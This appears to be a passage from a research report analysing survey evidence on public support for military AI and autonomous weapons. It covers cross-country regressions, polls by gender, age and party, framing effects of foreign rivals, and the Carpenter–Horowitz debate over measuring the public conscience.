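The autonomous system got the lowest rating of the six uses in every country. Jungherr and colleagues give 3.5 as the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale, but the midpoint is 4. Of the 54 averages (six uses in nine countries), the error affects only the British rating of the autonomous system, which lies between 3.5 and 4 and is therefore unfavorable rather than mildly favorable.

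The public can also be divided when the average rating is just above 4. German ratings of the autonomous system had a standard deviation of 1.91, close to the 2.0 that would result if equal numbers of people chose each point on the scale.

Respondents in all nine countries agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with average agreement ranging from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Spaniards averaged 6.09 but still rated the autonomous system fairly favorably, at 4.87. American voters in the Fox News poll likewise accepted autonomous weapons while insisting that a human make the final decision. The nine-country questionnaire probably made the system more acceptable by describing it as a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter more for an offensive weapon.

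Countries' support for military AI follows their optimism about AI much more closely than their hawkishness. The British are among the most hawkish publics in the table and the least favorable to military AI, while Spaniards and Taiwanese are fairly dovish and fairly favorable. China is at or near the top on every measure. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a four-country experiment in which Chinese respondents were again the most supportive. Small differences between countries deserve little weight because translation and national habits in using rating scales can shift an average by a tenth or two.

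Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, and the rest is among people within the same country.

### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues used a multilevel regression, a model that gives each country its own baseline and then estimates how much each trait adds to a person's support. Written out, with trust in major powers meaning trust in the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly, the model is roughly:

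support = country baseline
+ 0.45 × AI's benefits
+ 0.17 × hawkishness
+ 0.10 × AI's risks
+ 0.10 × confidence in the international order
− 0.02 × trust in major powers
− 0.01 × principled opposition to autonomous weapons
+ 0.008 × age in years
+ 0.10 if the person is a man

Each attitude is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. Other traits being equal, someone who rates AI's benefits three points higher than another person should support military AI by about 1.35 points more. A three-point difference in hawkishness corresponds to a difference of about half a point. Having a master's degree makes no difference to overall support, though people with one rated the autonomous system 0.14 points lower. Together, the traits account for about 39% of the variation in support.

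Principled opposition, the belief that autonomous weapons are wrong whatever their results, has almost no effect on support for the six uses taken together. But each additional point of principled opposition lowers support for the autonomous system alone by 0.13. People who think machines must not kill are evidently willing to let the army use AI for other work.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to oppose military AI, and people who trust international rules to see less need for it. Instead, both groups were slightly more favorable to military AI. The researchers suggest that some people who fear AI want their own army to have it because rivals will, or that a high risk rating partly reflects a belief that AI is important.

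Another possible explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers for almost any statement. This would raise the coefficients for benefits, risks and the international order together. It would affect hawkishness less, because one of the four statements on force ("never justified") is scored in reverse. The benefits coefficient is more than four times as large as either of the other two, so this habit cannot explain most of it. But the coefficient may still be somewhat too high, and the survey cannot show whether seeing benefits in AI increases support for an AI-equipped army or the reverse. Two of the four statements about benefits concern governments managing crises and humanity facing existential threats, and someone who already supports an AI-equipped army might well agree with both.

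### Sex and age after controlling for attitudes

Being a man adds 0.10 points to support, with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.15. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so if they follow a bell curve, a 0.10-point shift changes the share of people above any given rating by at most 3 percentage points. By comparison, Quinnipiac found a gap of 13 percentage points between American men and women on AI that selects targets.

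The two figures do not measure the same thing. The model compares men and women who have the same opinion of AI, the same hawkishness and the same trust in other countries. If men are more hawkish than women, and hawks like military AI, then that part of the gap shows up under hawkishness and disappears from the figure for sex. Suppose men rated AI's benefits half a point higher than women and were half a point more hawkish. The total gap would then be

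0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.41 points,

or about 13 percentage points near the middle of the scale, as wide as Quinnipiac's. These half-point differences are invented, because Jungherr and colleagues do not report men's and women's average attitudes. Their result is therefore compatible with a wide gender gap. It suggests only that attitudes would explain most of such a gap.

For the autonomous system, men's lead over women shrinks to 0.06, and the range just reaches zero. A man and a woman with the same attitudes would probably give nearly the same answer about it. Those attitudes include principled opposition, so if more women than men think machines must never kill, the model has removed that difference too.

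Older people are more favorable once the model controls for attitudes. Each standard deviation of age, about 16 years, adds 0.13 points, so a 65-year-old should score about a third of a point higher than a 25-year-old with the same opinions. For the autonomous system, the increase is 0.15 points per standard deviation. But the difference between the two people would disappear if the older one rated AI's benefits three-quarters of a point lower. Without each age group's average ratings, the model cannot show whether older people in these countries support military AI more than younger people overall.

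The model does not include party, so the 0.10 still contains any difference between men and women that comes from their party and does not also show in their attitudes to AI or to force. The researchers let the effect of each attitude vary by country, but they estimated a single figure for sex and a single figure for age across all nine countries. Their results therefore cannot show whether the American gaps are unusually wide.

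### The Ipsos surveys for campaigners

Ipsos asked online panels in about 25 countries one question about autonomous weapons three times between 2017 and early 2021. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned the second and third waves for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The question began with a statement that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, then defined them and distinguished them from drones. Mentioning morality may have raised opposition a little, but it should have affected men and women similarly.

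Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reports the first wave, and Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) breaks down the second wave by sex.

| Wave | Men in favor | Women in favor | Gap in support | Men opposed | Women opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 29% | 20% | 9 | – | – |
| November–December 2018 | 26% | 18% | 8 | 60% | 62% |
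| November 2020–January 2021 | 26% | 17% | 9 | 60% | 63% |

A dash marks a figure missing from the published summary.

The gap barely moved in four years, and majorities of both sexes were opposed. In the first wave, 45% of American men and 23% of American women were in favor. With about 500 of each, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is roughly 6 points, so the American gap was clearly wider than the average. However, that wave may have been unusual. Total American support was 34% in that wave and 24% in the next, reported in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

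The age gap in the first wave is the reverse of the one in the American polls of 2026. In January 2017, 41% of Americans under 35 supported autonomous weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, young adults were the age group least favorable to AI that selects targets. Most of the under-35s in 2017 were Millennials, who were almost as doubtful as Gen Z in the 2026 poll. If the gap were generational, Millennials should have been less supportive than older Americans in both years. Either young Americans have changed their minds, or the polls' different questions and sampling methods produce different age patterns. The evidence for a lifelong generational difference over military AI is therefore weaker than the drone polls suggested.

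Other countries showed an age gap similar to that of the United States in 2017. Worldwide that year, 29% of people under 35 favored autonomous weapons, compared with 18% of those aged 50 to 64. In 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work toward a treaty banning these weapons. Support ranged from 67% among people aged 18 to 24 to 78% among those aged 55 and over, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73 favour banning killer robots*.

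These results can be reconciled with those of Jungherr and colleagues. Younger people may like AI more, which would make them more willing to accept autonomous weapons overall, even if older people are more accepting than younger people who like AI just as much. Opinion may also have shifted since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which came after all the Ipsos waves in the table.

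### People who give no opinion

In the nine-country survey, "cannot assess" made up 28.5% of responses on military AI in France, 7.2% in Taiwan and 6.6% in China. Skipping was rare everywhere, at under 3%, so most people who chose "cannot assess" were probably unsure rather than hiding an opinion. About 12% of the sample rated none of the six uses.

Women, older people and less educated people were more likely to rate none of them. So were people with stronger principled objections to autonomous weapons and those who saw fewer benefits in AI. The people who gave no ratings therefore seem likely to be opponents, so an average of only those who answered probably overstates support.

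Leaving out respondents who could not assess the uses distorts the averages more in some countries than in others. If those respondents would have given a neutral 4, the French average would fall from 4.97 to about 4.7, while the Chinese average would fall by only a tenth of a point. Part of the apparent difference between Europe and China may therefore come from Europeans being more willing to admit that they don't know. France also had the largest undecided share in the last Ipsos wave, at 30%.

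Jungherr and colleagues handled missing ratings with multiple imputation. They filled each one with a rating from a respondent whose other answers were similar, repeated this to make 20 complete versions of the data, and pooled the results. Leaving out everyone who had rated nothing changed the male lead only slightly, from 0.10 points to 0.12. The method assumes that a woman who could not assess a use would have rated it as a similar woman did. If people without an opinion are warier than their other answers suggest, imputation cannot detect it.

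Non-answers have a bigger effect on simple percentages, as they did in Quinnipiac's poll. In the last Ipsos wave, 20% of women and 14% of men were unsure, which is why the gap was 9 points in support but only 3 in opposition. Among people with an opinion, 79% of women and 70% of men were opposed, a gap of 9 points. The European poll had the same pattern. 74% of women and 71% of men supported a ban, a negligible difference, but 17% of men and only 10% of women opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019).

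### Studies from single countries

Japanese studies agree more about the gender gap than about the age gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI, including a 2024 online survey by Arai and Matsumoto on autonomous weapons. Japanese men were more likely than women to support the weapons, and age made no difference. Respondents cared more about sparing civilians than soldiers and were more willing to use the weapons to defend Japan itself. They did not clearly prefer remote-controlled weapons to fully autonomous ones, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for human control found almost everywhere else.

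In an earlier Japanese survey, by Ikkatai and colleagues, people considered military use the most ethically troubling of four AI scenarios. According to *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), age was related to attitudes in all four scenarios, but sex in only some. That survey measured ethical concern about AI, and a person can find a weapon troubling and still want the country to have it. This may be why age mattered there and not in Arai and Matsumoto's survey. Japan also has many undecided people. In Ipsos's 2018 wave, 14% of Japanese respondents favored autonomous weapons, 48% opposed them and 38% took neither side. In Germany, 14% also favored them, but 72% were opposed.

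Biały and colleagues also report the SPAAI survey, in which 41% of respondents saw autonomous weapons as beneficial, and older men were the most likely to do so. 71% were concerned about the weapons. Concern was similar across most groups, though it was higher among the more educated (80%) than among people with no qualifications (64%). As in Ipsos's figures, the groups differ more in enthusiasm for the weapons than in worry about them.

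Researchers from Estonia, Austria and Norway asked civilians about self-driving military vehicles. Wolfgang Wagner, a social psychologist at the University of Tartu, says in Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots study shows* (2022) that most would accept them only if a person controlled them at all times. Participants in British focus groups, which Biały and colleagues also describe, similarly accepted AI in logistics but not in decisions to kill.

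### Left, right and fear of Russia

The closest foreign parallel to the American party gap is in opinion on drones, an older technology. Pew's 2013 survey found that people on the right in France, Germany and Spain were much more favorable to American drone strikes than people on the left. Hawkishness predicts support for military AI in all nine countries in Jungherr's survey, so a similar left–right division is likely wherever the right is more hawkish. The survey did not measure left–right position, so the size of any such division is unknown.

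In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrust Russia are more favorable to military AI, by 0.04 to 0.05 points for each point of distrust, or about 0.3 points between complete trust and none. The 36-percentage-point gap between Republicans and Democrats over AI target selection would be about 1.3 points on the same scale if opinions followed a bell curve. Distrust of Russia may also make people more hawkish, and that part of its effect is included in the model's estimate for hawkishness. Even so, the effect of distrust would have to be several times the model's estimate to match the American party gap.

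People who live near a threat do not necessarily favor military AI. Finland borders Russia, and Finns agreed more strongly than anyone except the Chinese that their country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to stop attacks by expansionist states. Yet they were less favorable to military AI than Spaniards, who are far from Russia and more optimistic about AI. In Taiwan, distrust of China had no clear connection with support for military AI, perhaps because people who disagree about China can still agree on the technology's value.

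In the United States, distrust of Russia and China made no clear difference either. Americans who trusted their own country to behave responsibly in the world were more favorable to military AI, by 0.06 points for each point of trust. Republicans probably trusted it more than Democrats did with Trump in the White House, so this small effect may reflect the party gap, which the survey did not measure.

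## Why are women and young Americans more opposed to military AI?

Women may be warier of military AI than men because they are warier of force, warier of AI, or more likely to be Democrats. Rough calculations suggest that party accounts for about 4 points of the 13-point gap between American men and women over AI that selects targets. Women's views of war and of AI could each account for a few more. The 25-point gap between Baby Boomers and Gen Z seems to have a different cause. Young Americans' opposition probably has more to do with war than with AI, since they use AI more than their elders, expect about as much good from it in their own lives, and are only slightly more Democratic.

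### The part that party explains

Quinnipiac's published tables do not separate Republican women from Republican men, so the gender gap within each party has to be estimated. This requires each party's level of support for AI target selection, which Quinnipiac reports, and the party affiliation of men and women. Nadeem (2026), in *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, reports party affiliation by gender for 5,511 adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed between January and June 2026. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

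| | Republican | Democratic | Neither | Expected support for AI target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 43% | 8% | 38.9% |
| Women | 38% | 52% | 11% | 35.3% |
| Support within each party group | 56% | 20% | 36% | – |

Expected support is the level each sex would show if Republican women answered exactly like Republican men, Democratic women like Democratic men, and so on. For men the sum is

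0.49 × 56 + 0.43 × 20 + 0.08 × 36 = 38.9.

The women's shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and dividing the women's total by 1.01 gives 35.3. The difference of 3.6 points is the part of the gender gap that comes from men and women having different party loyalties. The other 9 or so points are the gap between men and women with the same party loyalty.

The composition effect is similar with Pew's party shares from other years, at 3.8 points using the 2023 shares, 2.9 points using 2024 and 4.3 points using 2025.

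These figures are probably a little high. Quinnipiac's 56% covers only people who call themselves Republicans, and independents who lean Republican approved much less of Trump's handling of the Iran war. Men also make up more than half of Republicans, so some of the party gap is a gender gap, but correcting for this changes the result by only about a tenth of a point. Sampling error matters far more. The true gap between men and women could be anywhere from 7 to 19 points, so factors other than party could account for 3 to 15 points.

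The calculation also does not identify causes. Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI target selection partly because they disagree about war, so the 3.6 points already reflect some difference in views on the use of force.

### Women's doubts about AI

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, the gender gaps on AI in medicine and in daily life were wider than the gap on military targets. This suggests that women's greater opposition to military AI is not only an objection to killing.

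| Answer in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll | Men | Women | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 42% | 26% | 39% | 32% |
| AI will do more good than harm in health care | 51% | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| Support an AI data center in my community | 32% | 16% | 34% | 16% |
| Very concerned about AI | 32% | 44% | 28% | 49% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 24% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
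| Have never used AI tools | 26% | 28% | 34% | 26% |
| Support the military using AI to select targets | 42% | 29% | 56% | 20% |

Men and women differ more than the parties do on the benefits of AI, but the party gap on military targets is almost three times the gender gap.

Nearly as many women as men have now used AI, so women's doubts do not come from never having tried it. This near-parity is fairly recent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a Deloitte forecast that American women's use of generative AI would catch up with men's by the end of 2025, but its own survey in California suggested the gap was lasting longer. A gap also remains at work, where 36% of employed men and 28% of employed women used AI in Quinnipiac's poll. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that sex was the second-strongest predictor of attitudes to large language models, after use.

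The most direct test of why women see more risk in AI comes from Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three colleagues. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians through an online panel (Hedrih 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*) in November 2023 (Caltech, *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 (NDTV, *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*), so both groups, on average, leaned slightly toward disagreeing.

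Magistro and colleagues proposed two reasons for the difference. The first is that women are generally more averse to risk, which the researchers measured by asking people to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average, so people who take the certain $1,000 are avoiding risk. The second is that women are more exposed to the harm AI may do to workers. The researchers judged this exposure from people's education and occupation.

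They then ran an experiment in which people read about a company adopting generative AI, and varied the probability that the change would be good for the company's workforce on balance. Women's support fell more steeply than men's as that probability dropped. When the gains were certain, men and women gave similar answers, Magistro told Northeastern Global News in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*. Women were also 6 to 7 points more likely to say they did not know what AI's benefits were, just as they more often answer "no opinion" on military AI.

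If the same aversion applies to weapons, women should object most to systems whose mistakes are unpredictable, and the gender gap should narrow as evidence grows that a system is reliable. But participants in this experiment did not read about weapons, and a guaranteed gain in jobs has no obvious counterpart on a battlefield.

Women do not fear every aspect of AI more than men do. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares 1,151 men and women on nine kinds of worry. Men were more afraid of being replaced at work (2.95 against 2.83), and women were more afraid of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95). Both differences are tiny, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Quinnipiac found the opposite on jobs, with 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

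The gender difference has been steadier than the party difference. In 2021, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in AI that diagnoses illness or drives cars. It also found that women saw more risk than men in both uses and in AI generally. By 2026 Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but women were still more worried than men. AI in general has not become either party's issue. When NBC News asked voters in March which party would handle it better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, and a third said neither would do well (The Washington Times, 2026).

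### Dislike of war or dislike of AI?

In Quinnipiac's polling, the gender gap was 13 points on using AI to select targets and 12 points on using it for surveillance for security purposes. If women objected mainly to killing, the gap should be clearly wider on selecting targets.

A rough calculation shows how much women's view of AI could contribute. In the Economist/YouGov poll of March 2026, 45% of people who expected AI to be good for society would let the military use it any way it wants, compared with 18% of those who expected harm. Suppose the same figures applied to Quinnipiac's optimists and pessimists. Women have 16 points fewer optimists than men and 12 points more pessimists, so the difference is

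0.16 × 45 − 0.12 × 18 ≈ 5 points,

less about a point because more women are undecided. That leaves about 4 points of the 13.

Gallup's June poll can be used to estimate how much of the gender gap on AI comes from views of war. The parties were 71 points apart on the war with Iran and 36 points apart on AI target selection, or about half a point on AI for each point on the war. Men and women were 12 points apart on the war, which would translate into 6 points on AI. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the parties disagree about military AI only because they disagree about the war. They also disagree about Trump and about how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

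The 6 points for views on war already include most of the 3.6 for party, so adding the two would double-count. Views on war and AI together could account for about 10 of the 13 points, and the remainder is well within the margin of error. Both also mattered in the nine-country model, where a person's opinion of AI's benefits mattered more than hawkishness.

One older result conflicts with the explanation that women dislike both force and AI, which predicts that they would trail men most in support for autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analyzed two surveys of 1,000 Americans each, from 2018 and 2020, in which people rated their support for self-driving cars, automated surgery, automated cyber defense and autonomous weapons from 1 to 4. With party, age, education and familiarity with AI held constant, women in 2020 scored 0.42 points below men on cars,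 0.46 on surgery and 0.37 on cyber defense, but only 0.13 on weapons, a difference that could be due to chance.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that men were less willing to support weapons than any other use. Average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03, the lowest of the four uses, and when most men already reject a weapon, there is less room for women to be more opposed. But Ipsos found a 22-point gender gap among Americans in 2017, so the small gap in 2020 may also be due to one modest sample.

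### Why the heaviest users of AI support it least

Gen Z adults, those born since 1997, are the most likely to have used AI but the least likely to want the military to use it to choose targets. Experience with a technology doesn't necessarily make people favor all its uses.

Horowitz and colleagues tested that idea with an index from 0 to 5. People scored points for using AI at home or at work, for recognizing that film and music services rely on algorithms, and for answering two questions about machine learning correctly. Each extra point raised support by about 0.09 for autonomous cars, 0.10 for surgery and 0.06 for cyber defense. For autonomous weapons the effect was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. People who did better on the two machine learning questions were less favorable to the weapons.

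Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people never learn about weapons by using them. Someone who has ridden in a self-driving car has some idea of how well it works, whereas most people know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns. On this account, Gen Z's experience with chatbots gives them no reason to favor AI that selects targets, but this does not explain why they are more opposed than everyone else.

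| Answer in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll | Gen Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby Boomers | Silent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the military using AI to select targets | 24% | 27% | 42% | 49% | 47% |
| Have never used AI tools | 16% | 21% | 22% | 39% | 54% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 36% | 40% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
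| The people leading AI do not represent my interests | 52% | 56% | 46% | 43% | 19% |

Fear for jobs does not explain the generational differences on military AI well, though it is the most popular explanation for young people's hostility to AI and Gen Z is the most pessimistic generation about the labor market. Support for AI target selection is 15 points lower among Millennials than among Generation X, but the two generations differ by only 4 points on jobs. Even if expecting job losses divided people on target selection as sharply as party does, by 36 points, the 15-point difference between Gen Z and Baby Boomers on jobs would produce a gap of only about 5 points on target selection. Employed members of Gen Z are also no more worried about losing their own jobs (26%) than employed Baby Boomers (35%).

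Distrust of the people who build AI fits the pattern better, because the sharpest break among adults under 80 again falls between Millennials and Generation X. But Gen Z and Baby Boomers differ by only 9 points, which would account for about 3 points on targets by the same generous rule. Distrust of government has even less support as an explanation in these polls. Nearly equal shares of Gen Z (78%) and Baby Boomers (74%) say the government does too little to regulate AI. Data for Progress also found younger voters as willing as older ones to let the government force AI companies to cooperate with the military. Quinnipiac did not ask how much people trust the armed forces, which would have been a better test.

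Party adds about 3 to 5 points to the age gap, because younger Americans lean more Democratic. According to Nadeem, 56% of people born in the 2000s side with the Democrats and 37% with the Republicans. Among those born in the 1950s, 48% side with the Democrats and 44% with the Republicans, and among those born in the 1960s, 42% side with the Democrats and 49% with the Republicans.

General opinion of AI may explain a little more of the age gap, depending on the question. Gen Z is slightly more hopeful than Baby Boomers about AI in daily life and more likely to trust what it produces. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reviews earlier work that also found more trust in AI among young people. But in an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of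 those aged 40 or over. By the earlier calculation, a 12-point difference in general opinion corresponds to about 3 points on military use.

The NBC News poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's shows the widest age gap in general opinion of AI. NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3. Overall, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% negative, a net rating of −20. Only the Democratic Party and Iran rated lower, according to Fortune (2026). The lowest ratings came from voters aged 18 to 34, at −44, and women aged 18 to 49, at −41, while men over 50 were at +2. The sample included about 250 people under 35, so that group's rating has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the gap between them and older men is much too wide to be chance.

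Views of war remain the most likely explanation for the age gap. If each point of difference over the war accounts for half a point of difference over military AI, the 32-point age gap in Gallup's June poll on Iran would explain about 16 points of the 25-point age gap on AI target selection. As with the estimate for women, this is an upper estimate and includes the effect of party.

Memories of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan may explain why younger Americans are more opposed to military AI, since the oldest Millennials were 20 when the September 11 attacks happened. But Gen Z, which is slightly less favorable than Millennials, is too young to have such memories. Its oldest members were about six when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and its youngest adults were not yet born. Young people may have adopted their elders' judgment of those wars, or they may be reacting to the war that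 was in the news when Quinnipiac conducted its poll.

### Growing older, belonging to a generation, or living through 2026

An age gap in opinion on military AI can arise because people's views change as they age, because generations hold lastingly different views, or because events shift young people's views more than everyone else's.

A single survey cannot separate growing older from belonging to a generation, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born around 2001. Suppose support rises by *a* points with each year of age and by *b* points with each later year of birth. Across the ages in one survey, support then rises by *a* − *b* points a year. The middle of Gen Z is about 47 years younger than the middle of the Baby Boom, so Quinnipiac's 25-point gap gives

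*a* − *b* ≈ 0.5.

The survey fits two explanations of the age gap equally well. If people become more favorable to military AI as they age, today's young adults will become as favorable as their grandparents. If the gap instead reflects when people were born, they never will, and support will decline as older generations die.

Repeating the survey helps, but less than one might hope. Adding a third effect, *c*, for each calendar year gives

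support = *a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × survey year.

The survey year equals birth year plus age, so adding any number to *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers need an outside assumption to choose among the possible answers, such as that events did not push opinion steadily in one direction. Sudden changes are easier to interpret because, over two years, people age little and few are replaced by younger generations.

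The surveys so far suggest that the age divide changed suddenly. In Ipsos's 2017 poll, Americans under 35 were 13 points more favorable to autonomous weapons than those aged 50 to 64. In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues found no significant effect of age: a 65-year-old scored about 0.1 points above a 25-year-old of the same sex, party, education and familiarity with AI, on the scale from 1 to 4. By March 2026, young Americans were far less favorable than older ones to AI that selects targets. The three surveys used different questions, so the trend is uncertain, but nine years is too short for ageing or generational replacement to reverse the pattern.

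The party gap seems to have widened too. In the 2020 survey, a strong Republican scored only about 0.2 points above a strong Democrat on autonomous weapons. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, that is about 8 percentage points. In March 2026, Fox News found a 25-point gap in comfort with these weapons. Trump was president during both surveys, so having a Republican in the White House cannot fully explain the change.

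General opinion of AI also changes quickly. The share of Americans who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University. A generation's politics can change just as quickly. Among people born in the 1980s, the Democratic share was 57% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2026.

Quinnipiac asked about AI target selection in the fourth week of the Iran war, when AI had reportedly helped choose the targets. The war stayed unpopular, and by June 60% of voters thought it had not been worth it, according to Quinnipiac University's *60% of Voters Think U.S. Military Action Against Iran Was Not Worth* (2026). Quinnipiac has not repeated the question on targets. If it asked again after the war, a much narrower age gap would suggest that wartime circumstances explained much of the original gap, while an unchanged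 gap would suggest that age or generation did.

### Young men and young women

None of the March polls on military AI breaks down answers by age and sex together, so it is unknown whether young men share young women's opposition. Their party preferences are a reason to expect a difference. In Pew's 2026 survey, 49% of men under 30 sided with the Republicans, compared with 27% of women under 30. This 22-point gap is larger than the gaps of 8 to 11 points in older age groups. Repeating the party calculation for people under 30 gives an expected gender gap of 8 points on AI target selection, about twice the figure for all adults.

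Researchers disagree about whether this political split will last. PRRI's *Young Americans’ Partisanship and Ideology*, which uses data up to 2025, describes a widening gap between young men and women. Nadeem calls the gender gap largely similar across age groups, because Pew's samples of young men and women are small. The figures do fluctuate. Young men and women were only 9 points apart in 2024, and the Republican share among young women then fell by 17 points in two years.

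Young men are also more at ease with the technology. In Fox News's March poll, 81% of men under 45 were comfortable adopting new technology, compared with 60% of all voters. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) reports that 28% of men and 20% of women aged 18 to 24 used generative AI frequently.

The NBC ratings could support the opposite conclusion, depending on which groups they describe. The Washington Times attributes the −44 rating to men aged 18 to 34 and the −41 rating to women of the same age, rather than to all voters under 35 and women under 50. If the newspaper is right, young men dislike AI as much as young women do, even though they use it more.

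## Can threats, arguments and party leaders change who supports military AI?

Many Americans who oppose autonomous weapons accept them if other countries build them first. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI, surveyed 3,128 adults. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported American development of autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Almost all of the gain was in the share who "strongly support" the weapons, which rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

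Vigers and Lall write that men, older adults and Republicans were more supportive than women, younger adults and Democrats, but give no percentages. Axios gives figures by group only for the broader question of whether AI will be good for national security, on which men were 10 points more optimistic than women, and Republicans 13 points more than Democrats. These figures do not show whether the gaps over weapons narrow when the question mentions rivals.

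### Rivals and allies

In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Support rose from 30% to 45% when the question said adversaries were already developing such technology. Gallup found a similar rise, of 14 points, seven years later. When the Brookings question mentioned adversaries, 51% of men and 39% of women were in favor, a gap about as wide as the gender gaps in the March 2026 polls. Mentioning adversaries seems to raise support among women without bringing it level with men's, although Brookings did not publish the gender gap for the question without adversaries.

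A foreign threat may persuade older people more than younger ones. Among people aged 65 and over, 53% supported developing AI for warfare if adversaries did, a much higher share than among those aged 18 to 34. Younger Americans were the more favorable group in the 2017 Ipsos poll, which did not mention rivals. The two surveys also differed in sampling and wording, so this explanation is only a guess.

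The closest evidence on whether threats narrow the party gap comes from ITIF's survey, where the gap was much smaller on researching AI weapons than on deploying them. The research question mentioned defense against enemies. But research is also a smaller step than deployment, which could explain the difference.

*AI on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of foreign competition. Researchers surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This information raised support whether the other countries were rivals or allies. An ally's weapon is not much of a threat, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. People may also take other countries' choices as a sign that a weapon works or is becoming normal. The information did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.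 The study's abstract gives no effect sizes and no results by sex, age or party.

Higher stakes can increase support for autonomous weapons even when no other country is mentioned. In their 2020 survey, Horowitz and colleagues found that average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 4, still below the midpoint of 2.5, when the researchers described a situation of high importance to national security. These averages cover the whole sample, so they don't show which groups became more supportive.

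### Carpenter and Horowitz on the public conscience

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have a legal reason to care how firm public opposition is. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in war when no treaty covers a situation. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons would violate the clause.

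The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that claim by asking 1,000 Americans how they felt about fully autonomous weapons and inviting them to explain why in their own words. About 55% were opposed. Carpenter reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than other people, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Opponents tended to give moral reasons. According to Good Authority, supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians.

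Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of her question in 2016 with a less representative sample. He found 48% opposed, 38% in favor and 15% unsure. He also told randomly chosen respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Support rose, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

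Carpenter disagreed in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. Her main objection was that Horowitz had described only the weapons' advantages. He did not ask anyone to imagine a weapon that malfunctioned or killed civilians, and she thought questions like that would have pushed opinion the other way. She also argued that people who set aside a moral objection under pressure still hold it. In polls on torture during the Bush administration, some Americans accepted it when a question described a ticking bomb, but most remained opposed.

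Carpenter mistakenly wrote that *Atomic Aversion* had not measured the effect of civilian deaths, and a reader corrected her. When the story did not mention a difference in civilian deaths, about half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. When the story said the nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100, 39% still preferred it. Civilian deaths did reduce support, as Carpenter expected, but only by about 10 points in this case.

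Horowitz replied that he had measured how opinion responds to arguments, not the public conscience. He said he had left out weapons that were worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. He added that her neutral question has a bias of its own, because a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and the answer will look like an objection to autonomy.

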